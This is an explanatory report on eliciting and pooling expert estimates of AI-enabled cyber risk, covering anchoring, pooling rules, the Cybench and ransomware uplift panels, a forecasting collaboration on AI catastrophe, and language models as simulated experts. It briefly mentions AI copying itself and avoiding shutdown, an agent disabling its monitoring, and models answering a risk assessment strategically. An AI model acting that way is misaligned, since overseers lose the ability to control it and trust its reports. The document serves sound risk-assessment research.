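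Events that the first group called 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group gave its events an average probability of 34%, and 26% of them happened. The starting point matters, but neither group gave bounds before a best guess, so the comparison doesn't test whether asking for bounds first helps. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found an improvement from the four-part question, but they compared self-chosen confidence levels with fixed ones, so their result doesn't show the effect of order either. Still, asking for bounds first takes no extra work. The analyst can also show experts their own upper limit and ask how likely the truth is to exceed it. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance above the upper limit, so if the expert says 25%, the range is probably too narrow.

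Randomising the order of questions stops drift from always biasing the same ones, but it spreads the error without removing it. In the multiplication experiment, the average of the two medians is about 1,400, only about a thirtieth of the correct answer. Random order can also make it harder for experts to give consistent answers across increasing levels of capability. A simpler option is to give half the panel the tasks in rising order and half in falling order, and to report the gap between their estimates. Neither of SaferAI's studies used this design.

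Collecting first estimates before showing experts any numbers is probably the best remedy for anchoring in principle, and it also lets researchers measure how much each expert's estimate changes afterwards. But experts can still be anchored by published figures they remember or numbers they come up with themselves, and none of these AI studies compared panels with and without this step. Experts need a common baseline to estimate uplift, so they can first estimate the baseline themselves, revise it after seeing the evidence, and only then estimate success with AI. The extra questions are worth asking only for the parameters that affect the result most.

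### Splitting the panel

An analyst can measure how much a baseline affects experts' estimates by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a different baseline. For example, the experts might estimate how often a step of an attack succeeds with AI.

| | Baseline shown | Mean answer with AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 25% | 15 points, or a factor of 2.5 |
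| Second half | 30% | 37% | 7 points, or a factor of 1.2 |
| Difference | 20 points | 12 points | |

The share that carries over is 12/20, or 60%. If the same share carries over between the two baselines, a baseline that is 10 points too high raises the estimate with AI by about 6 points. The effect on uplift is more serious, because a developer that had promised extra safeguards if AI doubled attackers' success would have to add them based on estimates from the first half of the panel, but not based on those from the second.

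How much of the difference between the baselines should carry over to the answers depends on what the experts believe, so the 60% does not mean that 60% of the answer is bias. If experts accept the baseline and think that AI adds a fixed number of percentage points, all of the difference should carry over. If they think that AI turns a sixth of failures into successes, 10% becomes 25% and 30% becomes about 42%, so 83% of the difference should carry over. By either standard, these experts gave the baseline too little weight. But if they already had good independent evidence about attacks with AI, hardly any of the difference should carry over. The test can't show which case applies or which baseline is correct.

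The test also needs more people than most panels have. With five experts in each half, whose answers typically vary by 12 points within a half, the 95% interval for the carry-over runs from about −30% to 150%. It still runs from about 30% to 90% with thirty in each half. A small panel can narrow the interval somewhat by repeating the test on several questions and giving each expert the low baseline on some and the high baseline on others.

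The analyst should not present an invented baseline as fact. The anchoring test works best when two real sources disagree, for example when incident reports suggest 10% and forecasters say 30%. Each half of the panel sees a different source and answers, then everyone sees both sources and answers again. If the experts still can't tell which source is better, the analyst should calculate the risk with each baseline and report both results.

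## Combining the estimates and reporting disagreement

Experts on a panel rarely give the same final answers, so the analyst has to choose a rule for combining them. The choice often makes little difference for probabilities near 50%, but for rare events it can make the result several times larger or smaller.

### Four pooling rules

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an agent will leak a given customer's data within a year, and answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 4.4%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.8%. To calculate the last figure, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

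The mean is suitable for calculating expected loss. If the five experts are equally likely to be right, multiplying 4.4% by the damage gives the average of the losses they expect. But 90% of that 4.4% comes from one expert's estimate, and that expert may know something the others don't or may have misread the question.

The median would still be 1% if the highest answer were 90%. This protects the result against a single wild answer, but it also means the result doesn't reflect how worried the expert who gave that answer is, even if they are the only panelist who has seen the agent's logs.

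The geometric mean of odds gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in the odds, so an expert who lowers an estimate from 1% to 0.1% moves the pooled odds by the same factor as one who raises it from 1% to about 9%. The rule also has a property called external Bayesianity. If all the experts receive the same new evidence and respond to it correctly, pooling their estimates and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose two experts put the chance that an agent is dangerous at 10% and 50%, and then see a test result that is four times as likely from a dangerous agent as from a safe one. Their estimates should rise to 31% and 80%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57% in either order, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 63% if the analyst pools first and 55% if the experts update first.

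The geometric mean has the weakness of being very sensitive to extremely confident answers. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. In the data leak example, changing one answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% would cut the geometric mean by three-quarters but leave the arithmetic mean almost unchanged.

If the experts have given ranges, the analyst can average their whole distributions. Suppose one expert puts a step's success rate at 60%, with a 90% range from 50% to 70%, and another puts it at 33%, with a range from 23% to 43%. Averaging the limits of their ranges gives a range from 36.5% to 56.5%, which contains neither expert's best guess. If the two experts are equally credible and their uncertainty follows normal curves, averaging the distributions gives a curve with two peaks and a 90% range from about 25% to 68%. Under that curve, the chance that the true rate lies between 36.5% and 56.5%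 is only about 28%.

The mean of the combined distribution equals the average of the experts' means, but this method adds a range that reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreement. It probably also improves accuracy, judging by the 49 studies that Cooke and his co-authors collected.

### The pilot's fourth task

Murray and colleagues published the five experts' final answers on the Cybench pilot's fourth task, which were 60%, 55%, 60%, 33% and 33%. The mean is 48% and the median is 55%. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.92, which also corresponds to a probability of 48%.

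Two rules for combining the estimates both give 48%, but this is no reason to trust the figure, because the rules almost always give similar results when the answers lie in the middle of the scale. No expert's answer was close to 48%. One of the pilot's two groups gave estimates of 55% to 60%, more than double the 25% baseline without AI, and the other gave 33%, about a third above the baseline.

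The median matches an expert's answer only because one group had three members and the other had two. If one of the experts who said 60% had left early, the median would have been 44%, an answer that no expert gave.

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if AI at least doubles the success rate, to 50%. The developer would have to add them if it used the median, but not if it used the mean or the geometric mean of odds. Reporting that three experts put the rate above the threshold and two put it far below would be more informative. The mean is still reasonable for calculating an expected loss, where only the average number of successes matters.

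The experts' first answers were less divided:

| | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Mean | 44% | 48% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 44% | 48% |
| Median | 40% | 55% |

The median rose by 15 points because one expert moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion. The original 40% had been the only answer between the two camps, so a reader who saw only the final answers would think the panel had started out more sharply split than it did.

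Murray and colleagues also fitted a curve through the answers for all five tasks, giving less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed more. This stops a few noisy points from bending the curve too much. But the experts disagreed most about the hardest tasks, so the curve gives the least weight to the tasks that matter for stronger agents.

### Sampling one expert at a time

Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each of the ransomware panel's four-part answers. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which stay between 0% and 100% and can be strongly skewed in either direction. For counts and dollar amounts they use PERT distributions, which are beta distributions rescaled to a different range. They adjust the ends of that range numerically until the curve matches the expert's limits and confidence as closely as possible.

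They treat the best guess as the mode because people tend to report their most likely value when asked for a central estimate. But they warn against pooling the modes directly. In the earlier example of an expert estimating the number of gangs, the mean was almost 60% above the mode. If a risk model multiplies three independent quantities whose distributions all have this shape, using the modes gives only a quarter of the expected loss.

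To calculate the total risk, the computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, works out the annual loss, and repeats this many times. The result is an average of the nine experts' complete risk estimates. Averaging each parameter across the panel first can give a different result.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
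| Criminal groups | 50 | 200 | 125 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Success of the whole attack | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $320 million | $112.5 million |

The average of the two experts' losses is $170 million, but the loss calculated from their averaged parameters is only $112.5 million. Expert 2 expects more groups, more attempts and more successes, and the calculation multiplies these high values together. Averaging each parameter separately ignores the fact that the high values came from the same expert.

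Averaging each parameter separately can also produce an overestimate. If one expert expects 100 groups to make 10 attempts each, and another expects 10 groups to make 100 attempts each, both expect 1,000 attempts in total. Averaging their parameters gives 55 groups making 55 attempts each, or 3,025 attempts.

Keeping each expert's answers together also shows which disagreement contributes most to the difference between their totals. The two totals in the table differ by a factor of 16. The number of groups accounts for a factor of 4, attempts and success for a factor of 2 each, and damage for none. Murray and colleagues suggest using elicitation results this way to decide which parameters deserve more work.

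The method preserves the connections between an expert's best guesses, but it treats the expert's uncertainty about each parameter as independent. An expert who is unsure whether agents will be of any use to criminals may estimate every parameter too high or every one too low. Because the computer draws each value separately, each expert's range for the total loss is probably too narrow.

In a small panel, one expert can also determine the upper end of the combined distribution. If eight experts expect an annual loss of about $30 million and the ninth expects about $600 million, the mean is $93 million, and the top tenth of the distribution comes entirely from the ninth expert. A statement such as "there is a 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds $600 million" would then reflect only that expert's opinion. Since a few very high values pulled up the ransomware panel's mean, readers of its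 results would need to know how many experts those values came from.

### Why experts disagree

Experts may give different estimates because they read the question differently, have different evidence, or hold different views of how the world works. An analyst should find out which of these reasons apply before pooling the estimates.

If experts have read the question differently, as some did in the pilot, they are estimating different things, and no rule can combine their answers sensibly. The remedy is to clarify the question and ask again.

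Disagreements are easier to resolve when they come from differences in evidence. On the pilot's last task, one expert wrote that even fairly capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid web application firewalls. An expert who had not seen this could quickly learn it and adjust their estimate. If experts have shared everything they can and still differ somewhat, pooling their estimates is reasonable, because each may have experience that is hard to put into words.

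Experts with different views of how the world works often still disagree however much evidence they share. On the fourth task, a member of group A found the challenge very impressive, despite not following every stage of it, and answered 60%. A member of group B admitted they could not solve it within four hours but answered 35%, reasoning that building tools around a language model is still hard. Both thought the task was difficult, but they disagreed about what that implies for a real attack, and more detail about the task would not have resolved this. Murray and colleagues suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter in the real world, rather than about the measurements themselves.

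To find out why experts disagree, the analyst can ask them to restate the question in their own words and list the evidence behind their answers. After the discussion, the analyst could use the form to ask each expert what finding would move their estimate by at least ten points. If two experts name the same finding but expect opposite results, someone should try to obtain it. If neither can name one, more rounds will probably achieve little.

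### Searching for cruxes

The most thorough attempt to find out why experts disagree about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides investigate their disagreement together. For this project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

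The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which in this project were questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Suppose a yes to one question would move the concerned group from 25% to 27% and the sceptics from 0.1% to 1%, while a no would move them to 7% and 0%. The gap between the groups, now about 25 points, would become 26 or 7. If both answers are equally likely, the expected gap is 16.5 points, about a third smaller.

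Such questions are hard to find, because a strong crux has to be a near-term event on which the two sides already make very different forecasts. For the numbers in this example to be consistent, the concerned group must already put the probability of a yes at 90% and the sceptics at 10%. If both groups gave it the same probability, the expected gap between them would normally stay as it was, because nobody can reasonably expect to change their mind in a particular direction.

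One of the best questions the participants found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the two groups mostly cared about different questions. Near-term economic effects, which often come up in this debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

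The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with and understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of its summary was less sure, and pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first point on that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

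Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The groups disagreed because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the argument that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

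The project had only 22 participants, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in the effective altruism community referred the participants in the concerned group. The results therefore describe two ends of the debate, and experts with less extreme views might have converged more.

Dozens of hours of argument hardly moved the project's two groups, so an hour's workshop on AI agents is unlikely to reconcile experts who see the world differently. But questions about agents are narrower, and a test or trial could settle some of them within months. Murray and colleagues hope to register their models' predictions before the results of uplift trials come out. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether the optimists or the pessimists on a panel had been closer.

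Pooling the two groups' final medians would be of little use because the result depends more on the analyst's choice of rule than on what the participants learned. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

Some analysts think asking for a probability is itself a problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and that ignorance dominates when the risk is unprecedented. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.

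His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence guarantees a star on one side in six, so your "Belief" that a star will come up is 17%. Two sides certainly have no star, so the "Plausibility" of a star is four in six, or 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 33%. (If you instead give each hidden side an even chance of having a star, it is 42%, so the single number depends on an assumption about sides you have not seen.)

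Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who puts the chance that an agent will disable its monitoring at 10% could record [0.1, 0.9, 0] after extensive tests, or [0.01, 0.09, 0.9] with hardly any evidence. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone, so it is 10% in both cases. Plausibility, which is the first number plus ignorance, is 10% in the well-tested case and 91% in the other. A developer might accept the risk in the first case and order more tests in the second.

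Lohn applies the same idea to the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still given probabilities that differed by a factor of 250, if the sceptics had much more evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. Lohn does not claim this was so. Nobody asked the participants about this, and he thinks their arguments point to different levels of Belief.

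Combining such assessments is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on what the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Rest of each expert's view | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
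| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what remains. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, far below both experts' figures, because it treats the experts as independent sources who have each provided strong evidence against a catastrophe.

That assumption does not fit a panel whose members have read the same briefing and discussed it. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no event, with equal weights and no ignorance, is the same as the geometric mean of odds. It gives about 17% here. (Lohn says that, unlike an average, this rule gives the same answer in whatever order the analyst combines the experts. In fact the two behave alike in that respect, and external Bayesianity concerns new evidence,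 as described earlier.)

There are good reasons to keep asking for probabilities. Risk models multiply them, and a Belief of 3% with a Plausibility of 32% leaves the expected loss uncertain by a factor of ten, with no indication of which end is more likely. Analysts also know how to score probabilities against outcomes. Lohn concedes that the alternatives may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them, and that the combination rules can produce paradoxical results. He sees the alternatives mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly. Murray and colleagues considered such methods for their risk models but chose Bayesian networks, partly because the alternatives can require heavy computation.

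For many parameters, a range already shows how much the expert does not know, which is much of what Lohn wants. Lohn thinks probability often works for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. His proposal is most useful for single events, such as an agent causing a blackout next year, for which a range around a probability is hard to interpret.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems a sensible compromise. The answers need not enter the risk model, but they would show whether an estimate of 10% is based on a thousand tests or a guess.

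### A reporting checklist

The Cybench pilot's report is more open than most because it includes every first and final answer with the experts' written reasons, but it has gaps. Only one expert in group B left any written reasons, so readers know the others' thinking mainly from a summary of the group's discussion. The expert who dropped from 75% to 30% on the first task gave no reason. The table of answers also doesn't mark the two experts whose responses Murray and colleagues excluded for misreading the question, so readers can't check how much the exclusions changed the result.

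| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Individual answers | Every expert's estimates and ranges, under the same code for all questions, so that readers can calculate each expert's total |
| Both rounds | First and final answers side by side, including those of experts who dropped out |
| Reasons | Each expert's written reasons, and the reason for any large change |
| Exclusions | How many answers the analyst removed, why, and the result with and without them |
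| Pooled result | The main rule, chosen before the answers came in, and the results under the mean, the median, the geometric mean of odds and averaged distributions where these apply |
| Decision | The threshold or choice at stake, and which experts' estimates would lead to a different decision |

Suppose the two experts in the invented ransomware case were advising a developer that will not accept an expected loss above $150 million a year. Expert 1's estimate of $20 million is well within the limit, and Expert 2's $320 million is more than twice the limit. The pooled loss is $170 million, which is over the limit, if the analyst averages the experts' totals, and $112.5 million, which is under it, if the analyst averages their parameters. An analyst who reported only one of these figures would in effect make the decision for the developer. With all four figures, the developer can see that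 the experts disagree most about the number of criminal groups, and can look for better evidence on that before deciding whether to release the agent.

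## Using language models as panel members

SaferAI's nine human experts needed weeks or months to make the estimates for a single ransomware scenario. SaferAI's nine scenarios required thousands of estimates in total, so it used a language model to simulate the experts for the other eight.

The saving is enormous. Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, later repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts. One run took 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Repeating the Cybench pilot with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69, whereas SaferAI had offered each human expert $200. At these prices an analyst can ask again whenever a new agent comes out or someone disputes an assumption, which few human panels would put up with. (Fritz is also a co-author of the ransomware study, so the two teams are not entirely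 separate.)

### How a simulated panel works

In Lorenz and Fritz's procedure, Scalable Delphi, the analyst writes the question and a briefing, and software sends both to the same language model five times. Each time it adds a different persona, a short description of the expert the model should play. The cybersecurity personas are a defender with ten years' experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. For each persona, the model returns an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason.

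Another copy of the model, the mediator, summarises the answers anonymously, as a facilitator would. Each persona then revises or confirms its estimate, and the software takes the mean of the final answers, or the median for skewed quantities.

In SaferAI's version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays five cybersecurity experts. Murray and colleagues have the model work out what a benchmark task requires, make a first estimate, examine how confident it should be, and then answer. They use one round because a second made little difference to the quality of the estimates. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

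### A test with known answers

To test the panels, Lorenz and Fritz left out each result on three hacking benchmarks in turn and had the five personas estimate it from the rest. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error | Error from guessing the average of the other agents | Correlation with names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
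| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 points | 12.3 points | 0.30 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 points | 20.0 points | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 points | 16.7 points | −0.40 |

Memorized scores do not fully explain the panels' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for Cybench scores without showing them any other scores, the average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. On agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

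Nearly all the signal disappears when the panellists see only numbers, without the names of the agents or the benchmark. The negative correlations arise because a panellist who knows nothing else will guess close to the average of the remaining scores, and removing a high score lowers that average. Always guessing exactly the average would give a correlation of −1.

The BountyBench correlation somewhat overstates the panels' skill. Agents fix software flaws far more often than they find them, so knowing the type of task is enough to make a fair guess. Within one type of task, the correlation is 0.71 when names are shown.

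The panellists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. An analyst who fed such ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation would probably get a range for the expected loss that was far too narrow.

### From benchmark scores to real-world risk

Lorenz and Fritz would disqualify a simulated panel that fails the benchmark test, but a panel that passes may still be wrong about risk.

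This caution is justified because a panellist in the test fits a missing number into a list of similar numbers. One persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet but stronger than o3-mini, so it put GPT-4o's score between theirs. No such list exists for the number of gangs that will take up ransomware, and knowing which AI model is stronger helps little with that estimate.

The panels also made their largest error on CyberGym when the missing agent had outperformed every agent they could see. Risk analysts most need this kind of extrapolation, because questions about future risk usually concern AI systems stronger than any that attackers have used so far.

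The benchmark results therefore support using simulated panellists to estimate what an agent can do, but are much weaker evidence for using them to estimate uplift. Having them predict the results of randomised trials before publication would test their uplift estimates more directly. Human forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial, and a language model trained on what such people write could easily make the same mistake.

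### Close on probabilities, far apart on counts

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the questions from Murray and colleagues' Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points away from those of group A, the human group that expected more uplift. Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away and generally higher than group A's. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

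This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because when two human groups are so far apart, a simulated panel has a good chance of matching one of them closely, and nobody knows which group was right. Murray and colleagues report that SaferAI's simulated experts also agreed closely with one of the two groups. This was apparently the other group, since SaferAI says its simulated experts resembled the more conservative human experts.

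For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these quantities, so if two estimates are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower. In some comparisons, the simulated experts estimated an increase in total risk that was less than a tenth of the human panel's estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated results may systematically understate the total risk.

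Human and simulated experts probably agree on probabilities partly because they see the same baseline and cannot answer above 100%. A panellist who only added a few points to the baseline might also come close to the human answers. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, although they were told that an AI system able to solve the harder task can also solve the easier one.

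Lorenz and Fritz found the same weakness in estimates of counts. These are the panels' median final answers for the most capable AI system in the study, with the number of attacks per year that they imply.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

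The two models' estimates differ by a factor of almost 19. Both models' written reasons include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they don't explain the difference. GPT-5.1's estimate seems to be based on a skilled assistant for existing criminals, and Opus 4.1's on a tool that lets many more people become criminals. An analyst can't correct the models' estimates with a fixed factor, since Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts and Opus 4.1 gave higher ones.

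Language models had similar trouble with long-range estimates in a replication outside AI. In a 2019 study, 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to ice researchers simulated by two language models. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The 2019 study may have been in the models' training data, but if so, they did not simply repeat its estimates.

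Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that an analyst can update a study with little effort, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right, and it looks large. The new data covered only a few years and showed the ice sheets' contribution almost exactly on its 2000–2010 trend, yet the median for 2300 with strong warming fell by a fifth.

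### The ransom question

One of the largest gaps between the simulated and human ransomware panels came from wording. The form for estimating the ransom included the information that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. Experts had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks, so they could start from either $550,000 or 30% of it, which is $165,000.

The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000. The table shows the median first-round answers before and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to say that the amount was conditional on payment.

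| | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original question | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, clearer question | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, clearer question | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The new wording removed most of the gap. Opus 4.1 still gave higher figures than the human experts for the most capable AI, because it predicted that such a system would extract much larger ransoms.

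The simulated experts may have read the original question correctly. The literal mean across all successful attacks includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing, so $165,000 is the natural starting point. The human experts' figure of $550,000 is right only if the risk model multiplies by the payment rate elsewhere. In that case, starting from $165,000 counts the rate twice and makes the ransom losses too low by a factor of 3.3. Otherwise, starting from $550,000 makes them too high by the same factor.

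Discussion made one panel worse. Only one Opus 4.1 persona started from $550,000, and it first answered $575,000. After the mediator pointed out that one expert's answer was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its answer to $275,000 because it was "an outlier on the high side". The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suspected that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

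Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer. The reasons Opus 4.1 wrote for the panel never included the $165,000 figure, only phrases like "modest increases". Written reasons can therefore leave out what mattered most to the estimate. It would be safer to ask every panellist, human or simulated, to state the figure they started from.

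### Five personas, one model

Five personas run on the same model draw most of their information and opinions from that model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five experts. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much first-round answers to the ransomware questions differed between personas on one model, and between the two models when given the same persona.

| Average difference | Before discussion | After discussion |
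|---|---|---|
| Between personas on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Between models playing the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

An analyst who used only GPT-5.1 would see five expert personas whose answers were within about half a point of each other. The analyst could not tell from those answers that the same personas, run on another model, had settled more than four points away.

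The persona descriptions also matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" on the pilot's questions, the panel's average changed by 3 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Opus 4.1.

Averaging the answers of such similar panellists reduces error very little. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five of them reduces the typical error by about 4%, compared with 34% for five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the spread of the final answers. Adding models from different developers is better than adding personas, although these models were trained on much of the same text and may share its errors.

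Seed questions could help analysts choose between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tests Cooke-style weights on groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when the group included unreliable ones. Seed questions identified the unreliable models, including those that failed only in certain subjects. A language model can answer hundreds of seed questions without tiring, so chance would affect its weight much less than a human expert's. The analyst would still have to find questions whose answers were not in the training data.

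### When a model assesses its own family

SaferAI defined the state of the art on Cybench by what Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve, and used the same model to simulate the experts. The model was therefore estimating how much criminals would gain from an AI system about as good at hacking as itself. Jackson and colleagues call this problem "epistemic circularity".

If a model is wrong about what systems like it can do, its risk estimates will reflect that error. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically. The results so far show no consistent bias in favour of a model's own family, since one Anthropic model gave lower estimates than the human experts and another gave higher ones. But two models with different prompts are far too few to rule out such a bias, and future models may behave differently.

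A more ordinary danger is that a developer, when a run costs $11, can try several models, personas and wordings and publish the most convenient result. The analyst should fix the models, prompts and pooling rule in advance, include at least one model from another developer, and publish every run. Even then, Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated experts than of human ones, whose judgement has more institutional legitimacy. They suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight.

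### Defensible uses

Simulated panels are probably most useful for testing questions before human experts see them. An analyst can run a draft on two or three models and read the reasoning traces to see whether the panellists start from different figures. This would have exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question for a few dollars, before nine specialists spent weeks on the form.

Simulated panels can also save experts' time for the questions that need it. In the ransomware scenario, human experts would estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Simulated panels would estimate some of the step probabilities, and human experts would check a sample of those estimates. The case for dividing the work this way rests on very few comparisons between simulated and human estimates, all in cybersecurity. A team working on biological weapons or loss of control would need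 to make its own comparison first.

After a human panel has given its estimates, an analyst can rerun a simulated version of the panel when new evidence arrives. A large change in the simulated estimates would be a reason to reconvene the experts, even if those estimates are unreliable. The analyst can also show human experts the arguments from a simulated panel, but only after the experts have given their first answers, to avoid anchoring.

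Reports should present simulated estimates separately and exclude them from the human average. If SaferAI had added five personas generated by one language model to its nine-person ransomware panel, with equal weights, that model would have accounted for 36% of the total weight.

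## Whether structured elicitation beats informal judgement

A full Delphi or IDEA study takes weeks of scarce expert time, so it is justified only if it produces better estimates than quicker methods. A company that wants to know how often its agent will delete customers' files could instead ask its best specialist, hold a meeting and record the figure people settle on, or ask ten people separately and average their answers.

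The most important comparison is between the panel's final answer and the average of its members' first answers, because that average needs no discussion, feedback or facilitator. If the panel does better than one specialist but no better than that average, the company could have stopped after the first round.

Relying on one specialist is hard to defend, because in most of the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, the group did about as well as its most highly regarded member or better. The evidence on how structured elicitation compares with meetings and averages is less clear.

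### Counting the Delphi experiments

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). The table shows how many studies favoured each side. In the last column, each study counts as a coin toss and ties are excluded.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties | Chance of so uneven a score if the methods were equal |
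|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| An ordinary meeting | 5 | 1 | 2 | 22% |

A 12-to-2 split in Delphi's favour is unlikely to be luck, but many of the 12 results were weak. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, report that only five of the 12 studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by an amount that could be chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under certain conditions.

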